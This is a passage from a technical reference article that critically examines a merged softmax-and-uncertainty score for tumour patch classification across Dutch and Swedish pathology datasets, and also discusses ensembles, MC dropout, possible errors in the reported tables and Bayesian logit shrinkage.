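Below the minimum of 0.866, the order causes no trouble. Any threshold *t* on f between 0.5 and 0.866 divides the patches exactly as a single softmax threshold would, namely

s = 0.5 − √((1 − t)/2).

Raising the merged threshold from 0.6 to 0.85 is equivalent to raising the softmax threshold from about 0.05 to about 0.23.

This matters because Pocevičiūtė and colleagues present the merged score's main benefit as lower sensitivity to the choice of threshold. When they plotted accuracy against the threshold, some merged scores had high accuracy over a broad range, while the softmax score had a narrow peak. Part of that breadth could come from stretching the axis. If the plain softmax score is accurate at thresholds between 0.05 and 0.23, the merged score will be accurate from 0.6 to 0.85, even though no patch has become easier to classify. The plain score was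 in fact more accurate at 0.1 than at 0.5 or 0.9 on both the Dutch and the Swedish patches. Plotting the softmax results against a transformed threshold could produce an equally flat curve without an ensemble.

The equivalence is well known in research on thresholds. *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) shows that several ways of choosing a threshold amount to transforming the scores and then treating them as probabilities.

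A flat curve would still be useful if people tended to choose bad thresholds and the transformation made those choices less harmful. But it doesn't protect against a change in the scores themselves. Suppose a new scanner lowers the tumour logit by 2 relative to the healthy logit for every patch. A patch with s = 0.3 at the source hospital then has s = 0.05 at the target hospital, and its merged score falls from 0.92 to 0.60. With a merged threshold of 0.7, its label changes from tumour to healthy, just as it would with the equivalent softmax threshold of 0.11. Pocevičiūtė's doctoral thesis, *Generalisation and reliability of deep learning for digital pathology*, describes the combination as leading to "a more robust classification score". In this limiting case, the merged score is robust to the choice of threshold but no more robust than s to a change of scanner.

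*Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2026) shows that classifiers can make the same decisions at different thresholds. It compared a plain softmax classifier with Bayesian classifiers, which produce uncertainty estimates, for detecting retinal disease caused by diabetes. On one image collection, the softmax classifier and two Bayesian ones each missed no cases at a different low threshold, but all three gave the same large number of false alarms. On another collection, the softmax classifier and the Bayesian one both needed a threshold of 0.03 to miss no cases. At that threshold, the softmax classifier gave 928 false alarms and the Bayesian one 979, and the softmax classifier correctly cleared only about 10% of the people without referable disease.

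A fair test of a merged score would compare it with the softmax score at the same number of false alarms rather than at the same threshold, because lowering the softmax threshold also finds missed tumours and needs no extra computation.

### What disagreement adds

When the networks disagree, two patches with the same s can have different merged scores, which no transformation of s can achieve. For example, suppose the network that supplies s gives a tumour patch 0.1, while the other four give it 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7. The mean is 0.5, so the sample mean uncertainty is 1 and f is 1.00, compared with 0.68 if all five had given it 0.1. The merged rule would find this tumour at a threshold of 0.8, but a softmax threshold low enough to find it would also label every other patch with s above 0.1 as tumour.

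Patches like this one, where s is very low but the entropy of the mean is high, motivated the formula. In such a patch, the other networks must on average give higher tumour scores, so the ensemble mean is also higher than s, and one could use it directly. In the example, averaging alone raises the tumour score from 0.1 to 0.5. The formula is therefore worth using only if it does better than both the single network and the ensemble mean.

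For patches with low scores, the formula is actually quite close to using the mean. As long as the mean m is below 0.5, the sample mean uncertainty increases with m, and it is usually much larger than s, so f is roughly a stretched version of m. Above 0.5 it starts to work backwards. Suppose the first network gives a patch 0.5 and the other four all give 0.95. The mean is 0.86, u is 0.74 and f is also 0.74, so the patch is healthy at a threshold of 0.8. If the other four had given 0.3 instead, the mean would be 0.34 and f would be 0.95, and the patch would count as tumour. Strong support for tumour from four networks has lowered the merged score. (These examples, too, are this reference's own.)

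Pocevičiūtė and colleagues found little correlation between MC dropout uncertainty and softmax confidence. Patches that the network confidently and correctly calls healthy can therefore have high uncertainty, and the formula turns them into false alarms. Such disagreement makes the merged score different from s, but not necessarily better.

An ensemble's disagreement may also not contain much independent information. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) presents evidence against treating the variance between networks as separate from each network's own uncertainty, and advises caution in using ensembles to tell sources of uncertainty apart. If most of the variance follows how close the individual scores are to 0.5, real ensembles will behave more like the limiting case than one would expect given their extra computation.

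### How the settings change the boundary

The exponent y controls how much a moderately high s and a moderately high u combine to raise f. For a patch with s = 0.6 and u/P = 0.6, f is 1.20 with y = 1, 0.85 with y = 2 and 0.64 with y = 10. At a threshold of 0.8, the patch is classified as healthy only with y = 10.

A large y also causes the worst ordering errors. If all the networks agree and y = 2, the merged scores for s = 0.3 and s = 0.8 are 0.97 and 1.15, which is the right order. The ranking is still wrong above 0.5, where a patch at 0.7 ranks above one at 1, but no patch below 0.5 ranks above a patch between 0.5 and 1. Setting y = 10 creates the dip around 0.82 because s and u barely add together there. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues don't report results for other values of y.

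P moves the top edge of the boundary. A smaller P gives every uncertainty more weight, so more patches become positive. When all the networks agree, a merged threshold of 0.8 equals a softmax threshold of 0.18 if P = 1 but only 0.08 if P = 0.8. The effect can be larger for sample variance, since the variances may all be small. The patch with scores of 0.1, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7 has a variance of 0.044, so its merged score is 0.88 if P is 0.05 and 0.29 if P is 0.15. The same five predictions can therefore lead to opposite labels, depending on how uncertain the other patches in the dataset are.

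Pocevičiūtė and colleagues define P as a percentile "in the data" without specifying whether a new hospital should keep the source hospital's value or calculate its own. Keeping it could increase the number of positives at the new hospital. *Adapting Prediction Sets to Distribution Shifts Without Labels* (2024) found that the largest softmax score tends to be lower on shifted data. In a two-class problem, this means scores are closer to 0.5, which raises the entropy and the sample mean uncertainty. If the new hospital recalculates P instead, about 1% of its patches will by definition have u/P above 1 (unless many are tied). The rule labels these as tumour at every threshold up to 1, whatever their softmax scores, even if all the hospital's patches are healthy. On the 39,354 Swedish patches, that would be roughly 390 positives.

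The choice of measure has the largest effect on the relabelled axis. The table below gives the softmax threshold that is equivalent to each merged threshold if all the networks agree and y = 10. P is 1 for sample mean uncertainty and ln 2 (the maximum) for entropy. For variance and mutual information, any fixed positive P gives the same result.

| Threshold on f | Sample mean uncertainty | Entropy | Variance or mutual information |
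|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | all patches positive | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | all patches positive | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.80 |

Entropy stretches the axis most, with merged thresholds from 0.2 to 0.8 all equivalent to softmax thresholds below 0.25. The sample mean uncertainty leaves the lower half of the axis unused because it never goes below 0.5. Since P can't exceed 1, every merged threshold below 0.5 labels all patches as tumour, even when the networks disagree. Variance and mutual information are 0 when the networks agree, so f equals s.

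The measures also differ in which uncertain patches they push towards tumour. A merged score based on entropy or sample mean uncertainty does this both when every network gives an intermediate score and when the networks give confident but conflicting scores. A merged score based on variance or mutual information does it only when the networks' scores conflict.

Variance and mutual information can therefore help test why the accuracy curves are flat. If disagreement between the networks were the cause, these two measures should flatten the curve as well. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues single out sample mean uncertainty and entropy as the measures that changed its shape considerably, and both stretch the threshold axis even when the networks agree.

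## What the merged score did on slides from another hospital

Pocevičiūtė and colleagues trained five copies of ResNet-18, a small, widely used image network. The training and validation patches came from 270 slides of Camelyon16, the collection from two Dutch hospitals. One of the five networks supplied the softmax score s in every comparison. The deep ensemble used all five, while MC dropout and TTA each made 50 predictions per patch.

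They tested on Camelyon16's separate test slides and on BRLN, a collection from Linköping in Sweden, which they also divided by cancer subtype.

| Test set | Slides | Slides with tumour | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch (Camelyon16) | 129 | 49 | 40,940 |
| Swedish (BRLN) | 114 | 57 | 39,354 |
| Swedish, lobular | 71 | 14 | 6,960 |
| Swedish, ductal | 96 | 39 | 6,960 |

Half the patches in each set contain tumour. The lobular and ductal sets share 3,480 healthy patches and differ only in their 3,480 tumour patches.

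### Merging compared with plain averaging

Anyone who has trained five networks can simply average their scores. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues did this too, but they plotted the averaged results and put the merged scores in a table, so it is easy to read one without the other. The figures below for averaging and for best accuracy come from the plot legends in their preprint. Best accuracy is the highest point on each accuracy curve, at whatever threshold produces it on that test set.

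| Score | ROC-AUC, Dutch | ROC-AUC, Swedish | Best accuracy, Dutch | Best accuracy, Swedish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, s alone | 0.975 | 0.968 | 0.939 | 0.936 |
| Ensemble, averaged | 0.980 | 0.973 | 0.942 | 0.939 |
| Ensemble, merged using entropy | 0.980 | 0.972 | 0.943 | 0.940 |
| Ensemble, merged using sample mean uncertainty | 0.979 | 0.971 | 0.943 | 0.940 |
| Ensemble, merged using mutual information | 0.978 | 0.970 | 0.941 | 0.937 |
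| Ensemble, merged using variance | 0.975 | 0.968 | 0.942 | 0.938 |
| TTA, averaged | 0.977 | 0.969 | 0.942 | 0.937 |
| TTA, merged using entropy | 0.977 | 0.969 | 0.943 | 0.937 |

The best merged score and the plain average are practically tied. Merging leads by 0.001 in best accuracy, or about 40 patches at each hospital, and averaging leads by 0.001 in ROC-AUC on the Swedish patches. The best merged score uses entropy, which did best of four measures on these same test patches, so its results are slightly inflated. Almost all of the improvement over one network therefore seems to come from adding four more networks rather than from the formula.

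Variance and mutual information, which measure only disagreement between the networks, did less well in the formula than entropy. Variance did not change ROC-AUC, and mutual information raised it by 0.003 and 0.002, about half as much as entropy did. With TTA, some merged scores were slightly worse than s alone. The best accuracy on the Swedish patches was 0.933 with mutual information and 0.935 with variance, compared with 0.936 for the single network.

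Merging didn't reduce the drop in performance between the Dutch and Swedish patches, so it didn't make the classifier more robust to a new hospital. ROC-AUC falls by 0.007 for the single network, 0.007 for the average and 0.008 for the merged score with entropy, and best accuracy falls by 0.003 for all three. The extra networks improve performance by about the same small amount on both sets of patches.

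Gains of this size from averaging are normal. Thagaard and colleagues, who also averaged five networks, raised ROC-AUC from 0.965 to 0.973 at familiar hospitals and from 0.979 to 0.981 at a new one. Their largest gain, from 0.907 to 0.923, was on colon cancer metastases, where the single network had much more room to improve.

### Was the threshold less critical?

With entropy or sample mean uncertainty, the merged score's wide range of good thresholds carried over to the Swedish patches. Part of that width comes from stretching the threshold axis, as the previous section explained. The good softmax threshold was also almost the same at both hospitals, so there was very little for the merged score to correct.

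| Threshold on s | Accuracy, Dutch | Accuracy, Swedish |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.935 | 0.935 |
| 0.5 | 0.914 | 0.918 |
| 0.9 | 0.875 | 0.889 |
| Best on each test set | 0.939 | 0.936 |

A threshold of 0.1, chosen in the Netherlands, would have given an accuracy in Sweden about 0.001 below that of the best possible threshold, a difference of roughly 40 patches out of 39,354. At thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, accuracy was higher in Sweden than in the Netherlands. The scanner changes that Thiringer and colleagues measured had a much larger effect, and could switch the same slide from positive to negative. A wide curve would help after a shift like that only if it stayed in place when the scores moved, and the Swedish patches can't show whether it would.

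The same three accuracies also show, by this reference's own calculation, why low thresholds work so well here. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 changes the label only of patches that score between those values. Accuracy falls by 0.060 on the Dutch patches, so tumour patches must outnumber healthy ones in that range by about 2,460. In the Swedish set, the difference is about 1,810. Even between 0.1 and 0.5, where the usual threshold labels every patch healthy, tumour patches outnumber healthy ones by about 860 in the Dutch set and 670 in the Swedish set.

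Patches with a fairly low softmax score and high uncertainty tend to be tumour. Much the same pattern inspired the formula, and the fact that it held at the new hospital counts in the formula's favour. However, a softmax threshold of 0.1 already exploits this pattern with no extra computation.

The wide range of good thresholds also excludes 0.5, the threshold most people would try first. At 0.5, the merged score with sample mean uncertainty classifies practically every patch as tumour, so it gets 50% of the Swedish patches right, against 91.8% for the plain softmax score.

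### Finding the wrong predictions

The second experiment measured how well u identifies the single network's mistakes, without changing the labels. As a baseline, Pocevičiūtė and colleagues applied the sample mean uncertainty formula to the single network's score, which takes no extra predictions. The table gives the ROC-AUC for separating wrong from right predictions at three classification thresholds, with u computed from the ensemble in every row but the first.

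| Measure | Dutch, 0.1 | Dutch, 0.5 | Dutch, 0.9 | Swedish, 0.1 | Swedish, 0.5 | Swedish, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline from s alone | 0.723 | 0.798 | 0.879 | 0.712 | 0.779 | 0.850 |
| Sample mean uncertainty | 0.751 | 0.818 | 0.891 | 0.728 | 0.791 | 0.857 |
| Entropy | 0.751 | 0.818 | 0.891 | 0.700 | 0.766 | 0.833 |
| Variance | 0.762 | 0.824 | 0.889 | 0.707 | 0.768 | 0.831 |
| Mutual information | 0.770 | 0.828 | 0.886 | 0.712 | 0.769 | 0.827 |

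Every measure beats the baseline on the Dutch patches, by 0.007 to 0.047. On the Swedish patches, only the sample mean uncertainty beats it, by 0.016, 0.012 and 0.007 at the three thresholds, down from 0.028, 0.020 and 0.012 on the Dutch patches. TTA with the same measure scores 0.724, 0.788 and 0.856 on the Swedish patches, close to the ensemble.

According to the abstract, uncertainty estimates detect "between 70 and 90% of the mispredictions". This seems to be a misreading of ROC-AUC, because the ensemble's values run from 0.70 to 0.89 and the paper gives no detection rates. ROC-AUC measures only how well u ranks the predictions. How many errors u catches depends on how many correct predictions one flags with them. For example, if u followed bell curves of equal width for right and wrong predictions, a ROC-AUC of 0.79 would mean flagging about 38% of the correct predictions to catch 80%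 of the errors (again this reference's own calculation). At an accuracy of 91.8%, more than four out of five flagged patches would be correctly classified.

Error detection improves as the classification threshold rises and accuracy falls. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues take this as a hint that uncertainty is more useful for weaker models, but the choice of threshold is a simpler explanation. All these u values are highest when the score or mean score is 0.5, except variance and mutual information, which still tend to be high for middling scores. With a threshold of 0.9, patches that score around 0.5 are classified as healthy, and since most of them are tumour, the most uncertain predictions are mostly wrong. With a threshold of 0.1, the same patches are classified as tumour, so these predictions are mostly right and their high uncertainty makes u worse at detecting errors. The network is identical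 in both cases, and detection improves because a badly chosen threshold adds many errors that are easy to find.

### Two columns that should be identical

As shown earlier, entropy and sample mean uncertainty must have the same ROC-AUC for detecting errors. They do on the Dutch patches, for all three methods at all three thresholds, but on the Swedish patches entropy has a lower ROC-AUC in all nine cases, by 0.024 to 0.034. The same figures appear in the journal and the revised preprint.

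A gap this regular looks like one mistake affecting a whole block of results, not a few typing errors. The mistake may be in the step that compares uncertainty with errors, because it doesn't appear in the merged scores. When u comes from the ensemble, entropy is ahead of the sample mean uncertainty by 0.001 in the merged scores at both hospitals.

The mistake matters because Pocevičiūtė and colleagues use these figures to conclude that variance, entropy and mutual information "do not generalise well under the domain shift" and that only their own measure stays above the baseline. This can't be right for entropy, which should have the same value as their measure. At a threshold of 0.1, the ensemble's true value for both could be 0.728, which beats the baseline of 0.712, or 0.700, which doesn't. Variance and mutual information have no equivalent measure to check them against, but if the same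 problem lowered their results by a similar amount, they too would have beaten the baseline in Sweden.

The Swedish figures therefore don't show that one measure is better than another. They are also a poor basis for the paper's conclusion that transforming a single softmax score gives an uncertainty measure "less affected by the domain shift than the more established methods". The baseline is probably sound, and it did nearly as well as five networks. Its ROC-AUC fell by only 0.011 to 0.029 between the hospitals.

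### Lobular carcinoma

Merging helped most on lobular carcinoma, the subtype on which the network performed worst. When Pocevičiūtė and colleagues merged s with the ensemble's sample mean uncertainty, ROC-AUC rose from 0.899 to 0.908 on the lobular set and from 0.982 to 0.984 on the ductal set. (One sentence in the journal article gives the lobular starting point as 0.889, but the tables have 0.899.) Best accuracy rose from 0.863 to 0.871 for lobular patches but fell from 0.956 to 0.955 for ductal ones. TTA left the lobular ROC-AUC at 0.899.

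A gain of 0.008 in accuracy is about 56 patches. The lobular tumour patches came from only 14 slides, about 250 per slide on average, so a single slide could account for the whole gain. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues give no results for plain averaging on the two subtypes. Given how the two approaches compared on the full Swedish set, averaging might well have improved accuracy on lobular carcinoma just as much.

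Errors were more common and harder to detect in the lobular subtype than in the ductal one. At a threshold of 0.1, the network mislabelled 14.6% of the lobular set and 4.6% of the ductal set. The ensemble's ROC-AUC for detecting those errors was 0.593 on the lobular set and 0.784 on the ductal set, compared with 0.574 and 0.766 for the single-network baseline. One would expect the opposite pattern if uncertainty were generally more useful where a model is weak.

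The two sets share the same healthy patches and therefore the same false alarms, so the whole difference in accuracy, about 700 patches, must come from missed tumour. By this reference's calculation, at least 20% of the 3,480 lobular tumour patches therefore had a softmax score below 0.1. In the single-network baseline, a score near zero counts as a confident prediction. The ensemble was only slightly better at recognising these misses, which suggests that the other networks usually gave such patches low scores too. A merged score can only recover a missed tumour if u is high, so it can probably recover few of these.

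### The MC dropout results

MC dropout did much worse than everything else. Averaging its 50 predictions gave a ROC-AUC of 0.806 on the Dutch patches and 0.821 on the Swedish ones. The same kind of network, run once with all its units active, scored 0.975 and 0.968. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues conclude that MC dropout is the least suitable of the three methods, and doubt that a different dropout probability would have changed this.

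A drop that large is suspicious. The dropout layer sits just before the logits, so each pass computes them from about half of the last features, normally scaled up to compensate. Averaged over many passes, the difference between the logits is the same as in the ordinary network. The random variation pulls the mean softmax score towards 0.5 and may reorder some patches with similar scores, but it shouldn't severely disrupt the ranking. Thagaard and colleagues used the same design in the larger ResNet-50. At familiar hospitals, their ROC-AUC was 0.970 with MC dropout and 0.965 without it. At a new hospital, it was 0.977 with MC dropout and 0.979 without it.

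A fault in the setup is therefore more likely than a weakness of the method. One possible fault is the common programming mistake of switching the whole network to training mode to turn on dropout. This also changes how ResNet-18's batch normalisation layers work. They normally rescale features using stored averages, but in training mode they use the current batch of images, so a patch's score depends on which other patches are in its batch. This explanation is a guess, which the published description of the method neither confirms nor rules out.

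The figures for MC dropout still show what merging does when u is bad. When s was merged with entropy from MC dropout, the best accuracy at any threshold was 0.843 on the Dutch patches, compared with 0.939 for s alone. That is about 3,900 more mislabelled patches. Merging with variance instead lowered accuracy less, to 0.892 at best. With y = 10, the larger of s and u determines the outcome, so a patch with a misleadingly high u is labelled positive whatever s is. A hospital that bought such a system would need a way to detect when u is unreliable.

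### How much the differences can bear

The differences in all these comparisons are only a few thousandths, and Pocevičiūtė and colleagues give no confidence intervals. If the 39,354 patches were independent, the 95% margin around an accuracy of 0.94 would be about ±0.002. The real margin is probably wider, because the patches from each Swedish slide, about 345 on average, share a stain, scanner and patient. If the network misclassifies one patch of an unusual tumour, it will probably misclassify its neighbours.

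The usual remedy is to bootstrap by slide. One draws 114 slides at random from the 114, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference between the merged and the averaged score on their patches. Repeating this at least a thousand times shows how much the difference varies. Jarkman and colleagues, working with slides from the same Swedish hospital, did something similar for one model's slide-level AUC. Their 95% interval ran from 0.926 to 0.998 on the 129 Dutch test slides and from 0.800 to 0.998 on the Swedish ones. The difference between two scores on the same patches would vary less, since a hard slide is hard for both, but the test would probably not distinguish gaps of 0.001 between merging and averaging from zero. The lobular result is also based on just 14 slides with tumour.

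The choice of network adds more uncertainty. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues trained five networks but report the softmax results of only one. If that network was slightly worse than the others, any method that also uses the other four would look better than it is. Reporting all five separately would have shown whether an improvement of 0.004 or 0.005 is larger than the normal variation between training runs.

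Pathologists don't diagnose individual patches, and Pocevičiūtė and colleagues acknowledge that their results still need to be tested on whole slides. The merged score might do worse on slides. Jarkman and colleagues, for instance, scored each slide by its highest-scoring pixel, ignoring very small detections. Under a rule like that, one false alarm among thousands of healthy patches is enough to make a slide positive. Merging at a given threshold only adds positive patches, so it can increase but never reduce the number of healthy slides flagged.

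The study also tested only one target hospital, Linköping, where the shift was mild, so it gives little basis for generalising. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues call for studies of other pathology tasks, especially ones where accuracy is lower.

### How the findings were described, and what came later

In their discussion, Pocevičiūtė and colleagues call the value that uncertainty adds over the softmax score "quite limited", and leave open whether it would make a substantial difference in a clinic. Because the extra predictions take more computation, they describe a transformation of the single softmax score as an appealing alternative. Pocevičiūtė makes a stronger claim in the abstract of the 2023 thesis *Generalisation and reliability of deep learning for digital pathology*, describing the combined score as more robust and as "enhancing the overall performance and reliability of the classification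 process". The experiment supports a small gain in overall performance, which averaging matches, but it doesn't support the claim about robustness, at least not for a change of hospital.

The closest thing to a second test is *Benefits of spatial uncertainty aggregation for segmentation in digital pathology*, published in 2024 by three of the same four researchers. They trained five networks to score every pixel of a slide, averaged the scores, and counted a pixel as tumour if its average was above 0.95, a threshold they had fixed on Dutch validation slides. They then changed pixels in a band just below the threshold, such as 0.55 to 0.95, to tumour if their entropy was high enough. This method differs from the 2022 formula but uses the same idea that an uncertain negative is probably a missed tumour.

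Using the merged score lowered the Dice score, which measures the overlap between predicted and actual tumour and is 1 when they match exactly. It fell from 0.706 to between 0.628 and 0.680 on Dutch slides, depending on the band, and from 0.700 to between 0.672 and 0.681 on Swedish slides. About 80% of the relabelled pixels were tumour in the Dutch slides, but only about 40% were in the Swedish slides. The procedure also falsely marked tumour on nearly every healthy slide, including 104 of the 107 from Sweden.

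Averaging the entropy over connected regions, and relabelling whole regions at a time, worked better. The Dice score rose by up to 0.003 on Dutch slides and 0.004 on Swedish ones. But 31 to 65 of the 107 healthy Swedish slides gained false tumour areas, compared with 6 to 25 of the 80 Dutch ones. Neither version changed the ROC-AUC for whole slides. The researchers concluded that this kind of uncertainty estimate is sensitive to domain shift and may not be suitable where it occurs.

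The pixel version had a problem that the paper doesn't discuss, and the analysis of it here is this reference's own. The entropy was computed from the same averaged score it was meant to correct. With two classes and a score above 0.5, entropy falls as the score rises, so the pixels with the highest entropy in the band are those with the lowest scores. A pixel at 0.60 has an entropy of 0.67 and one at 0.90 has an entropy of 0.33, so the rule would change the first to tumour before the second. Lowering the threshold would have relabelled the pixel at 0.90 first, which is more sensible. The failure is therefore good evidence against using the entropy of the mean in this way, but weak evidence about whether disagreement between networks could help.

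Brief literature searches in December 2026 found no study that reused the 2022 formula or tested it on other data. Other work on uncertainty in pathology has mostly used u to withhold predictions. For example, Tchokponhoue and colleagues used validation slides to set an entropy limit and rejected test slides above it, without changing any labels.

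## When an uncertainty measure can change a prediction for the better

The merged score of Pocevičiūtė and colleagues did no better than a plain average, but that result covers only one formula and one pair of hospitals. Another way of combining s and u might work. Whether any formula can work depends on how s and u relate to the true label.

### The condition for a gain

Suppose a hospital had an unlimited supply of labelled patches. It could take all the patches with nearly the same s and nearly the same u, and calculate the share that contain tumour. That share is the probability of tumour given both numbers, P(tumour | s, u). No other score computed from s and u has a higher ROC-AUC, and labelling a patch as tumour whenever this probability is above 0.5 gives the highest accuracy possible from s and u.

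Therefore, u helps only if it provides information about the label that s does not. If 30% of the patches with s = 0.3 are tumour whether u is high or low, using u cannot improve the predictions for those patches. u never adds information when it is computed from s alone, as in the single-network baseline in the 2022 study.

An uncertainty measure u can improve the ranking of patches without improving their labels. Suppose that among patches with s = 0.3, 20% of those with low u are tumour and 45% of those with high u are. Moving the high-u patches up the ranking would raise ROC-AUC, but at a threshold of 0.5 the best label for both groups is still "healthy". To improve accuracy, u has to identify a group of patches whose probability of tumour is on the other side of the threshold from s.

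Under domain shift, developers estimate the relation between s, u and the label at the source hospital, and that relation must also hold at the target hospital.

### Flipping uncertain negatives at two hospitals

In an invented example, 200 of the source hospital's patches with s near 0.3 are highly uncertain, and 60% of these are tumour. The classifier classifies them all as healthy, so flipping them to positive looks like a good rule. At the target hospital, an unfamiliar stain makes the networks uncertain about healthy tissue. There, 300 patches with s near 0.3 are highly uncertain, but only 10% of these are tumour.

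| Highly uncertain patches with s near 0.3 | Source hospital | Target hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 120 | 30 |
| Healthy | 80 | 270 |
| Correct labels without flipping | 80 | 270 |
| Correct labels after flipping | 120 | 30 |
| Change | +40 | −240 |

If the rule changes n negative predictions to tumour, and a share p of them are actually tumour, the number of correct labels changes by n(2p − 1). It rises when p is above one half and falls when p is below. In the later segmentation study by Pocevičiūtė's group, the share of relabelled pixels that were tumour fell on opposite sides of one half for the Dutch and Swedish slides.

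Without labels, the target hospital could detect that it has more uncertain patches than the source, but not that the share of tumour among those uncertain patches had fallen from 60% to 10%.

If missing a tumour patch were nine times as bad as a false alarm, flipping would break even at the target hospital, because the 30 tumour patches it found would offset its 270 false alarms. But the sensible threshold for a calibrated score would then be 0.1, so the patches scoring near 0.3 would already be classified as positive without using u.

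### Uncertainty has no direction of its own

The rule failed because high uncertainty does not mean "probably tumour". Entropy treats both classes alike, and *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation* (2026) uses this symmetry to prove that, under a standard approximation explained below, entropy rises with the variance of a logit whichever class the logit favours.

Any direction has to come from the data, and Bayes' rule shows how. For patches with a given s, a high u multiplies the odds of tumour by

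P(high u | tumour, s) / P(high u | healthy, s).

Suppose the source hospital has 1,000 patches with s near 0.3, of which 300 are tumour. High uncertainty then occurs in 120 of the 300 tumour patches (40%) and 80 of the 700 healthy ones (11%), so it multiplies the odds by 3.5, from 3:7 to 3:2. If the target hospital also has 300 tumour patches among 1,000, high uncertainty occurs in 10% of the tumour patches and 39% of the healthy ones. The factor is now 0.26, and the same reading of u is evidence against tumour. (These calculations are this reference's own.)

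The factor depends on which kinds of tissue are difficult for the networks, and a new stain, scanner or patient group can easily change that. A formula that always treats uncertainty as evidence of tumour, like the 2022 one, relies on the factor staying above 1.

### Shrinking the logit

A Bayesian classifier combines a score with its uncertainty. It has a probability distribution over weights instead of a single set of weights, so each image has a distribution of logits. With two classes, the ordinary softmax score converts only the mean difference between the logits into a probability. The Bayesian score averages the probabilities over the whole distribution and is usually closer to 0.5.

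That average has no exact formula when the logit follows a bell curve, but an approximation usually credited to David MacKay (1992) is simple. It divides the mean logit by a number that grows with the variance:

shrunken logit = m / √(1 + πv/8)

The derivation uses the probit function Φ(x), the chance that a standard bell-curve variable is below x.

1. Averaging a probit over a bell curve gives another probit. If the logit *a* has mean *m* and variance *v*, the average of Φ(a) is exactly Φ(m/√(1 + v)). This is because Φ(a) is the chance that an independent standard variable falls below *a*, and the difference between the two has mean −m and variance 1 + v, as *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (2026) sets out.
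2. The two-class softmax function has nearly the same S shape as a stretched probit, Φ(λa). *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, chooses λ so that the two curves are equally steep at 0. The slopes there are 1/4 and λ/√(2π), so λ = √(π/8).
3. Replacing the softmax function with the stretched probit, taking the average and converting back gives MacKay's formula.

For example, a logit of 2 corresponds to a score of 0.88. If its variance is 10, the divisor is √4.93, or 2.22, which reduces the logit to 0.90 and the score to 0.71. A larger variance would bring the score closer to 0.5 but never past it, because dividing by a positive number does not change the logit's sign. With the same variance of 10, the score for a logit of −2 would rise from 0.12 to 0.29, since the sign of *m* determines whether the score rises or falls and *v* affects only how far it moves.

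Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, present this as an advantage. One can take a finished network, fit a bell curve around its trained weights and get more cautious scores with the same accuracy at 0.5. They contrast this with MC dropout, which can move the boundary between the classes. The guarantee does not depend on MacKay's approximation, at least with two classes. Exact averaging over any distribution of logits that is symmetric around *m* also leaves the score on the same side of 0.5, because each logit above *m* has a counterpart equally far below it. (This extension is this reference's own.)

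Kristiadi and colleagues' main result concerns images far from the training data, where ordinary ReLU networks become almost completely confident. They prove that a Gaussian distribution over the last layer's weights alone is enough to prevent this, although wrong predictions stay wrong. Far from the data, moving an image's features ten times further out multiplies the logit by about 10 and its variance by about 100. A logit of 2 with a variance of 10 then becomes 20 with a variance of 1,000. The ordinary score is now practically 1, but the score adjusted for variance is only 0.73.

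### When shrinkage changes a decision

At thresholds other than 0.5, shrinkage can change labels. At a threshold of 0.8, the drop in score from 0.88 to 0.71 would change the label from tumour to healthy. At a threshold of 0.1, a patch with a logit of −3 and a variance of 10 would change from healthy to tumour, because its score rises from 0.05 to 0.21. Shrinkage therefore moves uncertain negatives towards tumour when the threshold is below 0.5, as the 2022 formula was meant to do, and uncertain positives towards healthy when the threshold is above 0.5.

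Sadatsafavi and Riley (2026), in *Progression to the mean*, explain why the averaged probability should be compared with a threshold. Let z be the harm of treating someone unnecessarily, divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of treating someone who needs it. The expected benefit of treatment is linear in the patient's risk, so treatment is worthwhile on average exactly when the mean risk is at least z. Two patients with the same mean risk should therefore get the same decision, even if one estimate is far less certain.

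Their example is a 61-year-old who has had a heart attack. A model fitted to 500 patients, 27 of whom died within 30 days, gives a risk of 3.6% when only the best estimate of its coefficients is used. Averaging over the uncertainty in the coefficients gives 4.0%, which they consider a plausible threshold for treatment, and MacKay's formula gives 4.1%. The interval around the estimate is wide, from 1.3% to 9.1%, but this uncertainty affects the decision only by changing the mean.

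They also measured net benefit, which counts true positives and subtracts false positives weighted by z/(1 − z), where z is the decision threshold. With models fitted to 500 patients and a threshold of 2%, averaging raised net benefit by about 20%, from 0.0253 to 0.0303 on a standardised scale. With 1,000 patients the gain was only about 4% (an average calculated for this reference from their results). In simulations, averaging helped at low thresholds but caused a small loss at the highest one. The loss probably occurred because most risks were below 50%, so moving them towards 50% made the predictions slightly too high overall.

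Using uncertainty can therefore improve decisions when the uncertainty comes from having too little training data. But Sadatsafavi and Riley tested every model on the same population its training data came from, so their results don't show whether this holds at a different hospital.

A change of hospital can also cause errors that shrinkage cannot correct. For example, the score of the patch from the start of this reference fell from 0.82 to 0.38 after the images changed. With a variance of 10, shrinkage would raise the score to 0.44, which is more cautious but still below 0.5. Restoring the original label would require adding to the logit or lowering the threshold.

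### The order of two images can still reverse

Shrinkage cannot change accuracy at a threshold of 0.5, but it can change ROC-AUC because variance differs between images. For example, image A might have a higher logit than image B but also far more uncertainty.

| Image | Mean logit | Variance | Score before shrinking | Score after shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 10 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

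Both images are still classified as tumour, but B now ranks above A. This raises ROC-AUC if B is tumour and A is healthy, and lowers it if the reverse is true. Uncertainty helps the ranking here only if confident scores with high variance are wrong more often than confident scores with low variance, which is the general condition stated earlier.

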